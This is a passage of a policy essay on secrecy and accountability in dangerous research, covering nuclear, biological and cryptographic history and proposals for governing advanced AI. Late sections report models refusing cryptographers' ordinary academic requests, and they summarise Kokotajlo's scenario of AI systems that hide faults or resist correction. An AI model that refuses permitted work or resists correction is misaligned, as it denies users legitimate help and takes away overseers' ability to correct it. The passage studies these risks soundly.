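| Warns at once but withholds the method | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 |
| Waits six months, then warns | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 |
| Never warns, so defenders learn from the first attack | Month 12 | Month 36 | 24 |

With these invented numbers, withholding the method helps most when the warning is immediate, and staying silent is no better than publishing the attack. In practice silence could be worse, because a foreign spy agency that broke the encryption would try to hide its success. New encryption can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded and can decrypt later, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting such messages now.

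A harder decision is whether to name the algorithm. Naming it would help defenders decide what to replace first, but it would tell rivals where to look. If naming it cut the replacement time from 24 months to 18 and the rivals' search from 12 months to 9, the exposure would fall from 12 months to 9. If it shortened the search by more months than the replacement, the exposure would grow. The NSA and the companies may have made this calculation, but they have not published it.

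### Pauses, clearances and a first look

The government also wanted to influence the companies' future research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report of December 6, relies on two unnamed people, who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been on hold since October, and both said Google had practically stopped in November. The NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do, and require that it see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

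On December 8 the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies (Satter, 2026, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend*). It did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

Some people in the industry welcomed government control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on December 6 that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". On December 8 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving certain dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories. The same day Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to find new ways to break widely used cryptography. It expected the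 ban to affect fewer than 0.006% of Opus sessions but admitted it might block some legitimate mathematics and the design of new ciphers.

The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal an attack that nobody has found. EternalBlue shows how much damage a theft can do. In his post *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts a pause if the consequences of a break would be bad enough. He thinks it would gain between a few months and a year or two, but warns that defenders would not know what was about to break and that progress in AI would keep making the breaks easier to find. If a rival discovers a flaw during the pause, defenders are in the bottom row of the table.

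Some discoveries in cryptography stayed secret for years, which suggests that critics go too far when they doubt that the pause would slow rivals at all. Soghoian, for example, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". But the secret of differential cryptanalysis lasted sixteen years. James Ellis, at Britain's code-breaking agency, conceived of public-key cryptography in 1970, and Diffie and Hellman published the idea only in 1976. It lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. Few people worked on cryptography then, however. Mowshowitz expects Chinese developers to catch up in about twelve months, and another commentator he quotes expects six to nine.

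*Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, is mainly about the harm to engineers who repair encryption. They need AI to understand a new attack, find vulnerable systems and design replacements. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, while start-ups and universities go without. Colleagues had already told him that the models now refused their ordinary academic requests. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for a Washington policy institute, makes a similar argument. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers at American companies might even lose access to their own results. The Restricted Data rules could similarly bar inventors from possessing their own inventions.

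The proposed first look also creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that reads foreign messages benefits when a flaw stays open. The NSA has abused defenders' trust before. In 2006 NIST adopted a random-number generator that the NSA had championed. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret for predicting its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. In 2015 the network company Juniper found that an intruder had altered code in its products. Outside researchers worked out that the intruder had taken over the suspected American back door by replacing a constant in the generator.

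Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies reported. There is no public evidence that it did, and the agency's quick public warning counts slightly against it. But under a first-look rule, outsiders would have to trust the NSA to give such a warning every time, even when silence would help its spies. It would be safer to send the findings to the NSA, NIST and a few independent cryptographers at the same time, so that the cryptographers could object to a delay.

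### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what can happen when nobody outside a secret group can object. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspectors. Within about two years, the government had expanded its programme under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It is a clear case of abuse, since the government could not have defended it in public. It was also a strange investment, because weapons that the government denied having could not deter anyone.

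On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, said that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started without replacing it. He heard this from colleagues, so the details are uncertain.

Local doctors did not recognise anthrax until about April 10. Antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them soon after breathing in the spores, and some victims became ill as much as six weeks after the leak. An immediate warning from the laboratory would therefore probably have saved lives. Officials later handed out antibiotics and vaccinated people, but they blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records.

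By 1980, American intelligence analysts suspected a leak from the laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and prominent opponent of biological weapons, found the Soviet account plausible after talking to Soviet doctors. On this question the analysts, who had secret information, did better than a leading outsider, but they could not prove their case, and the argument lasted more than a decade.

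Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson went to the city with a team in 1992 and mapped where victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. In 1994 he published this evidence, which contradicted his earlier view. By then President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, had admitted that the military was responsible.

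Vetting scientists does not remove the danger from insiders in a more open country either. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had studied anthrax at an Army laboratory for many years. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

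### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was about legal, peaceful research. The virus rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin reported making versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Both teams had American government funding.

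That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. Its members feared that a hostile group or a careless laboratory might use those details. Supporters of full publication answered that health officials could compare the altered viruses with those in wild birds and spot a dangerous change early. They also thought the results would help justify making vaccines in advance.

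A compromise would have given the details only to people with a good reason to see them, but nobody could work out how to do this in time. Officials would have had to choose the recipients in many countries, and American laws on exports and on public access to government records were also obstacles. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta in September, before the board gave its advice.

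In February 2012 a group of experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

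There is no public evidence that anyone has used the papers to cause harm. That is mildly reassuring, but a very rare disaster is still possible. The benefits have also been hard to demonstrate, because health officials cannot test most wild birds and a virus may become dangerous through changes other than the ones in the papers.

The argument about publication came too late to address the risk of accidents, because both viruses already existed. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the government stopped funding research likely to make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. Funding resumed in December 2017 with a new review process. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier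 calculated a risk many orders of magnitude lower, mostly because he put more trust in his laboratory's precautions. Reviewers could have weighed such estimates before funding the experiments, when a refusal would have prevented both the virus and the instructions for making it.

### Which restrictions were worth it?

The value of restricting information in these cases depended largely on whether defenders could use the information, how soon rivals would find it, and who could check the people holding it.

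| Secret | Could defenders have used it? | When did others get it? | Who outside could check the holders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | Yes, to design better ciphers | After about 16 years | Almost nobody |
| EternalBlue | Yes, to repair Windows | After five years or more, by theft | No independent public body |
| AI findings of 2026 | Yes, even without the method | Estimates of 6 to 12 months | Unclear |
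| Sverdlovsk leak | Yes, to treat people at once | After more than a decade | Nobody |
| H5N1 methods | Only a little | Within months, through publication | Funders, journals and an advisory board |

Secrecy was hardest to defend at Sverdlovsk, where doctors could have acted on a simple warning that would not have taught anyone to make a weapon. It was easier to defend for EternalBlue because the NSA gained intelligence from it, but a repair would have protected every Windows user, and the agency was a poor judge of its own ability to prevent theft. The case for secrecy was better for DES because IBM used the secret to protect the public. On the first test, the case was strongest for the H5N1 methods, since defenders could do little with them quickly. The restriction still failed because nobody could work out in time how to give the details only to the people who needed them.

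For the weaknesses of 2026, this favours keeping the attack methods secret for months while telling defenders what to replace. It gives much less support to requiring clearances for a whole field of research. The case for tighter control would be stronger if rivals turned out to be several years behind, but independent cryptographers would then also have more time to check the NSA's decisions.

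## Can a small group keep secrets and still answer to others?

The NSA may be right to hide how someone could break today's encryption, but that doesn't make it a good judge of its own conduct. A middle position between elite-only control and full publicity is to let a few people keep the secrets but make them answer to somebody outside the group. Most democratic governments claim to do this already. How well it works depends largely on what the outsiders can find out.

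### Sagar's dilemma

In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that the middle position is much harder to achieve than it sounds. Someone has to judge how much harm a disclosure would do, which requires seeing the secret. Democracies leave that judgment to the executive branch, meaning the president and the agencies. Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence", because the executive is also the party suspected of abusing secrecy.

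Legislators and judges could examine secrets on the public's behalf, but they depend on the executive for information. Most members of the Senate's intelligence committee learned from the news that President George W. Bush had authorised wiretaps without warrants. Judges can order agencies to release classified files, but they have almost always accepted the agencies' warnings that release would cause harm.

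Sagar thinks the problem would remain even if the overseers could see everything and overrule the executive, because the overseers would then be making the final decisions in secret. A committee run by the president's party might protect the president, and one run by the other party might hide or release secrets for its own advantage. Citizens could not tell whether either was happening.

Leakers avoid this difficulty because they do not need the executive's cooperation. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar finds that leakers and the press expose more abuses than Congress or the courts do. But the people who publish secrets are "neither elected by the people nor appointed by their representatives", in a passage Manosevitz quotes in his review of the book for a CIA journal. Readers can't check an anonymous source any better than they can check an official. Sagar would accept a leak only if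 it reveals an abuse of power, rests on strong evidence and does not put the public in disproportionate danger.

This argument shows that no overseer can give citizens certainty, but citizens may not need it. People trust a bank's auditors without seeing the accounts, partly because a bank that lies is likely to fail in public. There is less reason for such trust when a secret may never come out. This suggests that oversight works best when the overseers' interests differ from the secret-keepers' and the truth will probably come out later.

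### Making the rule public

The political theorist Dennis Thompson thinks secrecy can be legitimate if citizens can openly decide which kinds of secret to allow. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* gives his phrase for this, "second order publicity about first order secrecy". In a version he wrote with Amy Gutmann, a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that details are hidden. This lets citizens debate the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards.

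Restricted Data passes the first part of this test because Congress created the category in a published law. Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders fail it because voters did not know they existed. In *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson (2004) noted that even the rules for classifying information had been secret until recently.

Sagar objects that admitting a secret exists can sometimes give it away. His example is the budget of the US intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former CIA head, told Congress that publishing even a single total would "very shortly" lead to a description of the details. But the government has published a total every year since 2007 and kept the details classified. (Many of them came out in 2013, but through Edward Snowden's leak.) In this case at least, officials overestimated the danger of publishing the total.

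Even with a public rule, someone must decide whether a particular secret falls under it. Thompson accepts that this requires looking at each case, so his test needs overseers who have seen the secrets.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, had about as much power as a legislature could give to overseers with security clearances. It could write bills, which joint committees normally can't do, and Congress usually passed them. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission needed legislation from the committee to build new facilities, and from 1963 to spend any money. The committee also had expert staff with clearances. It used its power well when it inspected American nuclear weapons in Europe and pressed for better control over them, which led to coded locks.

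But the committee usually wanted the Commission to produce more. It pushed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and civilian power reactors. In 1957 it produced a law limiting what the industry would have to pay after a reactor accident. Several of its leading members came from states with large atomic laboratories or plants, such as New Mexico and Washington. Other legislators had less access to the secrets and tended to defer to the committee. Because of this secrecy, almost no one else in Congress could make informed criticisms, and the committee often had little wish to. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among others.

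Today's intelligence committees have almost the opposite weakness. Ten years after the September 11 attacks, Amy Zegart blamed their poor performance on limited expertise and weak control over the agencies' budgets. The Joint Committee had plenty of expertise and budget control, so these are evidently not enough for good oversight. Giving the same access to a second committee with no interest in promoting atomic energy might have helped.

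Even weak committees can have an effect. *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (Nedal and Schramm, 2024) compares the congressional record with American covert operations abroad and argues that attention from Congress restrained these operations more than scholars had assumed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023), most legislatures in democracies scrutinise their armed forces much less than Congress does.

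### A safety board with one member

A technical board can have more expertise than a committee of politicians and fewer reasons to promote the programme. The Department of Energy's weapons plants long had little outside supervision of their safety. In the 1980s the press reported contaminated air, soil and water around the plants, and in 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Board oversees about 100 facilities at ten sites, but its mandate excludes the safety of the weapons themselves, which the Drell panel reviewed in 1990.

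The Board cannot enforce its recommendations, as AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* points out. Its influence comes from publicity, because the energy secretary must respond publicly to its formal recommendations. This accountability is real but limited, since the Board can find out the facts and embarrass the department, but someone else has to impose any other consequence.

The Board can now barely do even this. It should have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and it needs three for a quorum. It fell to two in January 2025. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left that October when his term ended, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, as Shetty (2025) reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. GAO warned in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) that a single member could not issue formal recommendations or hold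 hearings. Board officials also feared that the department would take their letters less seriously.

The Board became this weak without anyone abolishing it or dismissing its members. A law for the 2020 budget year stopped most members from serving after their terms expired, so a president can now disable the Board by not nominating anyone. Some of its earlier troubles were its own fault. GAO reports that quarrels among the members had damaged its work, though by 2025 it had carried out 36 of the 41 reforms that reviewers recommended.

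The staff still inspect the sites. In September 2026 they reported that a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico had narrowly avoided two accidents the month before, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says* (2026). Lee also still sends advice. After a government shutdown, Lee's *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (2026) urged the department to keep enough federal safety staff at work during any future one.

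The Board has also had trouble getting access. In 2018 the department issued an order that sharply limited the Board's contact with the department's contractors (Defense Daily, *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*). Congress then gave the Board a legal right to prompt and unfettered access. Yet in summer 2026 the Board's chair told Congress that the Board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, operational databases or schedules of highly hazardous work (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

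The schedules matter because they let inspectors choose which operations to watch. Suppose a site carries out 100 operations, ten of them unsafe, and inspectors have time to watch ten. If they choose at random from a full list, they have a 67% chance of seeing at least one unsafe operation. If the site's managers choose and want to look good, the inspectors have no chance. Doubling the number of inspectors would not help much, because the managers have 90 safe operations to show them.

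### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

An inspector general works inside an agency, and so has much better access than a visiting committee, but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general discovered that the MKULTRA project was still drugging people without their knowledge, and the agency suspended the tests about ten years after they had begun.

A president can remove an inspector general more easily than deceive one. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 at once, including those at the Defense and Energy departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

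Employees who see an abuse can also report it without leaking. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an urgent complaint to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. This answers part of Sagar's objection to leakers, since somebody with access to the facts reviews the complaint before it goes further.

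In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The inspector general then told Congress's intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. Congress and the press demanded to see it, and the government released it within weeks.

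This is Thompson's idea on a small scale. The inspector general kept the secret but revealed that it existed, which was enough for other people to act. The result might have been different if the president had already replaced the inspector general with someone more loyal.

### Opening the files later

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed that governments publish their secrets once publication could no longer do harm. Officials could then act in private but would know that the public would eventually judge them. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most files automatically after 25 years unless they took specific steps to keep them secret. The order does not apply to Restricted Data.

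Even Bentham admitted that secrecy about defence and foreign relations has no obvious time limit. The executive usually decides when disclosure would no longer do harm, so an official with something to hide can claim that it still would. Later officials may also protect earlier ones. In 2001 President George W. Bush issued an order that let sitting presidents withhold their predecessors' papers, shortly before the archives were due to open Ronald Reagan's. Those papers were expected to cover the Iran-Contra affair, which involved Bush's father. President Obama revoked the order in 2009.

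A 25-year wait is also too long to hold most officials to account, since they will have retired or died. Records released that late are more useful for correcting mistaken lessons, such as the belief that firmness alone ended the Cuban missile crisis. Congress could set a shorter wait for records that reveal little to an enemy, such as reports of accidents and injuries.

A commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan studied the whole U.S. government secrecy system and reported unanimously in March 1997. It described secrecy as a form of government regulation that limits what citizens may know rather than what they may do. Most regulations are published, but citizens often can't tell when information has been kept secret. The commission found that too much secrecy leaves policymakers badly informed, lets agencies avoid accountability and prevents informed public debate. It also concluded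 that agencies would protect important secrets better if they had fewer secrets to keep.

One of its examples was Venona, a project to decode Soviet spies' telegrams. By 1950 American officials had proof of a large Soviet spy network, and the Soviet government knew they had it, but the American public did not. Many Americans therefore doubted the guilt of Julius Rosenberg, whom the government executed in 1953 for atomic espionage. The telegrams, which became public in 1995, strengthened the case against him. In this instance secrecy damaged trust in a government that was largely telling the truth.

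The commission wanted Congress to pass a law defining what officials may classify, but Congress did not pass one. Thompson cites an official count of more than 3.5 million new secrets a year. If 1,000 independent reviewers shared them equally, each would judge about 14 every working day. Spending on classification rose from $8.65 billion in 2007 to $18.39 billion in 2017, according to the National Intelligence University (2023), and the responsible office has not reported a figure since. Hiding the cost of secrecy would be hard to justify on Thompson's test, because publishing the total would not reveal any of the secrets.

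### Do countries with oversight do better?

The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues that the promise of later disclosure can make a country stronger, though defenders of secrecy often assume that oversight weakens it. Citizens who expect to learn the truth eventually have more reason to trust their leaders now, so the leaders can keep secrets and still win support for a policy that requires sacrifices.

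In *A Boom with Review*, Colaresi (2012) tested this with new data on whether democracies had freedom-of-information laws that cover national security, a legislature with powers to investigate, and a free press. He then compared how the countries did in international disputes using a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each side an ability score. A side with score a beats a side with score b with probability a/(a + b). With invented scores, a country rated 3 would beat a country rated 2 in 60% of disputes. If oversight raised its score to 4, it would win 67%.

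Colaresi found that democracies with these institutions were more likely to win disputes than democracies without them, and inflicted more casualties on their enemies. His book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) also links oversight to higher military spending and more public support for military action. Its appendix, *Formal Models, Data, and Statistical Results* (2014), repeats the analysis with other statistical models and a different index of oversight.

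The evidence is limited because countries with oversight may also have better armies or more competent governments, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* pointed out in 2018 that nobody had yet confirmed the theory's prediction that countries with more oversight keep more secrets during a crisis. Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, noted that such committees mostly examine surveillance of a country's own citizens and rarely deal with foreign policy.

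Winning a dispute is also different from avoiding errors or abuse, and higher enemy casualties are not good in themselves. Colaresi's results are reasonable evidence against the claim that oversight cripples a country, but much weaker evidence on whether it would have grounded the SRAM-A sooner or led to warnings for the uranium miners.

### Control by an international authority

The most ambitious plan for holding the owners of a dangerous technology to account would have taken the technology away from national governments. In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on controlling atomic energy. It appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Oppenheimer supplied many of their ideas, and the State Department published their report that March.

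The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or control the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still use less dangerous materials under licence. The report rejected a system that relied mainly on inspection because, if countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to prove that none was secretly helping to make bombs, and the people running the plants would control most of the information.

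This was a clever answer to the problem Sagar later described. The authority would not have to ask anyone what was happening in the plants, because its own staff would run them. If a country opened its own uranium mine, that alone would show it was breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would not gain an overwhelming advantage. Other countries would have perhaps a year to respond before it could build many bombs.

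Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He presented this version on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a very different proposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | An international authority | Each country |
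| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a later stage, with no fixed date | Once controls are working | Within three months of a treaty taking effect |
| How violators are punished | Left open | By the United Nations, without a veto | Under each country's own laws |

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Moscow also expected American allies to outvote it in any new authority. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks continued until 1948 without an agreement.

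Baruch's insistence on ending the veto made a deal harder, but the Acheson-Lilienthal version would probably have failed too. Stalin showed no sign that he was willing to stop his own bomb project, and many American officials liked the plan partly because they expected him to refuse it.

The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied these negotiations in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that a radical plan could win wide support, some of it cynical. They also found that secrecy was important in the deliberations and probably harmful. It limited who could take part before Hiroshima, and afterwards it left the public and many officials poorly informed.

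Several episodes fit their finding. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make international control harder to achieve, but the public could not read their report until 1946. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good uranium ore. His survey of the world's ore was secret, so outside geologists could not correct him. Even Truman was surprised to learn in April 1947 how few bombs the United States had. Americans had therefore debated whether to give up their advantage without knowing how large it was or how long it would last.

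The consultants also suggested that the authority could "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in other forms of the same element to make them hard to use in bombs. The technical basis for this was secret, so readers could not judge it. Within weeks the government published a more cautious statement from a group of its scientists. If the United States had relied on denaturing, it could have been a serious mistake, because plutonium poorly suited to weapons can still explode.

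Better information might have led the United States to make a more realistic offer, but Stalin would still have wanted a bomb. The harm secrecy did to the debate is therefore clearer than any harm it did to the chances of a treaty.

The idea still has supporters. In *Nuclear Weapons Under Supranational Authority*, Cheneval (2024) proposes giving an international body sole control over storing, studying and testing nuclear weapons. He argues that even a small chance of disaster in each crisis adds up over centuries, but he would keep some nuclear capability in case humanity needs to deflect an asteroid. His model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries created in 1951 so that none of them could secretly prepare for war.

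That community had a court and an assembly to supervise it, and coal production did not have to be secret. A nuclear authority would have to hide weapon designs from most of the people it served, and no stronger government could step in if its managers misused the weapons. Its member states would need inspectors whom the managers could not dismiss or keep from seeing the files, protections the United States has not managed to guarantee for its own Safety Board.

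## Who should control the most advanced AI, and who should know about it?

Private companies hold the most advanced AI in late 2026, and their best models are stronger than the ones they release. The companies acknowledge that these stronger models exist. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the encryption weaknesses they disclosed in December, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's August report on its own risks refers to two internal models. But outsiders depend mostly on the companies to learn what these models can do.

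The head of each company also decides when to release a model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei with a US president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. The comparison fits the concentration of authority better than the harm, because a missile kills within half an hour, whereas the harm from a model comes later, when some users turn it to malicious ends.

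### The case for a single project

Some people would prefer to have one closely guarded, government-controlled project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

The best argument for a single centralized project is that it would end competition between American companies. A company that stops to fix a dangerous fault may lose customers and investors to one that carries on. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's own safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single project could decide in advance when to pause, and no other American company would gain from it.

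A government might also guard the technology better than companies would. A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites found that companies may need state help to keep their weights from a determined foreign government. Having one developer would also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If ten companies can each release a model that helps people make biological weapons, the one that most underestimates the danger can release its model even if the other nine refuse.

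These arguments mostly leave out rivals abroad. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an American race for AGI would carry three dangers: another country might win, fear of losing might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI. They don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. If they are right, a crash programme in Washington could push China into the race.

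### A Manhattan Project for AI

The idea reached Congress in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members of the commission, which advises Congress, voted for the report. Despite the name, its two specific steps would have left the work with existing companies. Congress would fund long contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the industry's supplies the highest priority rating. Neither step concerned safety or specified who would check the work.

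Later proposals would divide power differently. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump spoke warmly of a partnership in which the government might own part of the AI companies. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Companies would keep their models but would need the department's approval to deploy advanced ones. The bill would also pause advanced development until the department had written its rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

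Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features that would make a central AGI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development.

| Feature | What the project would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Get warnings about dangerous abilities to its leaders fast, and protect staff who raise concerns |
| Pause protocols | Set limits in advance, and let both staff and leaders halt training |
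| Board oversight | Give technical experts the legal power to approve or block major steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Keep the people who estimate the danger separate from the people who manage it |
| Geopolitics division | Track other countries' progress and plan for crises, including theft of the weights or a power grab inside the project |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries are obeying a future agreement to limit AI, perhaps with devices built into chips |
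| Automated research plan | Limit what AI may do to speed up its own development, and put it to work on safety too |

The pause protocols are modeled on Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. Any technician who feared an imminent disaster could have one designated colleague halt a training run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping. The technician might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board.

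The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training a model, before using it internally and before giving it access to more systems. At each one, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The Drell panel had wanted the same rule for nuclear weapons.

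Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed its own rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, while other countries carried on. The president, having founded the project to win a race, would then be under great pressure to overrule its board. The rules would be easier to keep if the government had never promised to win. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND gave similar advice that year, saying the United States should spend money now on keeping its options open because nobody knows which strategy is best.

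Most of the seven features also make some insiders answer to other insiders. That is better than nothing, but Sandia's engineers could warn many cleared colleagues and superiors about the SRAM-A missile, and it still stayed on alert for 16 years. Congress would also have to stop a president from leaving the board's seats empty, as has happened at the nuclear safety board.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

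In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would make an AGI project far more dangerous, whether a company or a government ran it.

He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before telling the public. He expects the leaders of the first AGI project to wait longer, because they would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and competitors speeding up. Meanwhile, they would use the system to build stronger ones. Few people would need to know, since AI would do much of the research.

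A few dozen people might then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the executives to bring in the president early, because a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one who was already involved would be more likely to consider the whistleblower a traitor.

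Kokotajlo then considers what happens if training goes wrong. Some faults leave an AI system willing to let people find and correct them, while others make it hide the fault or resist correction. If a system is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their computers, a single fault that makes it resist correction could be catastrophic. He expects hurried development to produce at least a few such faults.

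If training goes well, the same few people will control a system more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a smaller temptation, in which leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear a trial and ask the AI how to avoid it.

The claim about missed faults is the best-supported part of this argument, because a few dozen people with the same employer and training will share blind spots. His prediction that companies will hide AGI for months is less certain. By late 2026, companies had published discoveries made with internal models and let some outsiders test those models. But the companies chose when to do this, and they could choose differently once a model was good enough to run their research without customers or new investors.

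Kokotajlo once thought openness would be worse than secrecy because it would provoke a race that somebody careless might win. He changed his mind because he came to believe rivals are already racing as hard as they can. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about an AGI project anyway, just as Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project when most of Congress did not.

He would still keep the weights away from terrorists. Under his proposals, a company whose models passed certain tests would have to publish the best results of its internal models. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using internally. It would also publish its safety case and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission. He admits that the same small group would still make the decisions, though they would hear from many more people first.

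*AI 2040*, a later AI Futures Project scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, goes further by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The world also delays superintelligence until 2040 in this scenario, so the plan is meant for countries that have agreed to stop racing and would be much riskier for a country that hadn't.

### Would disclosure help rivals?

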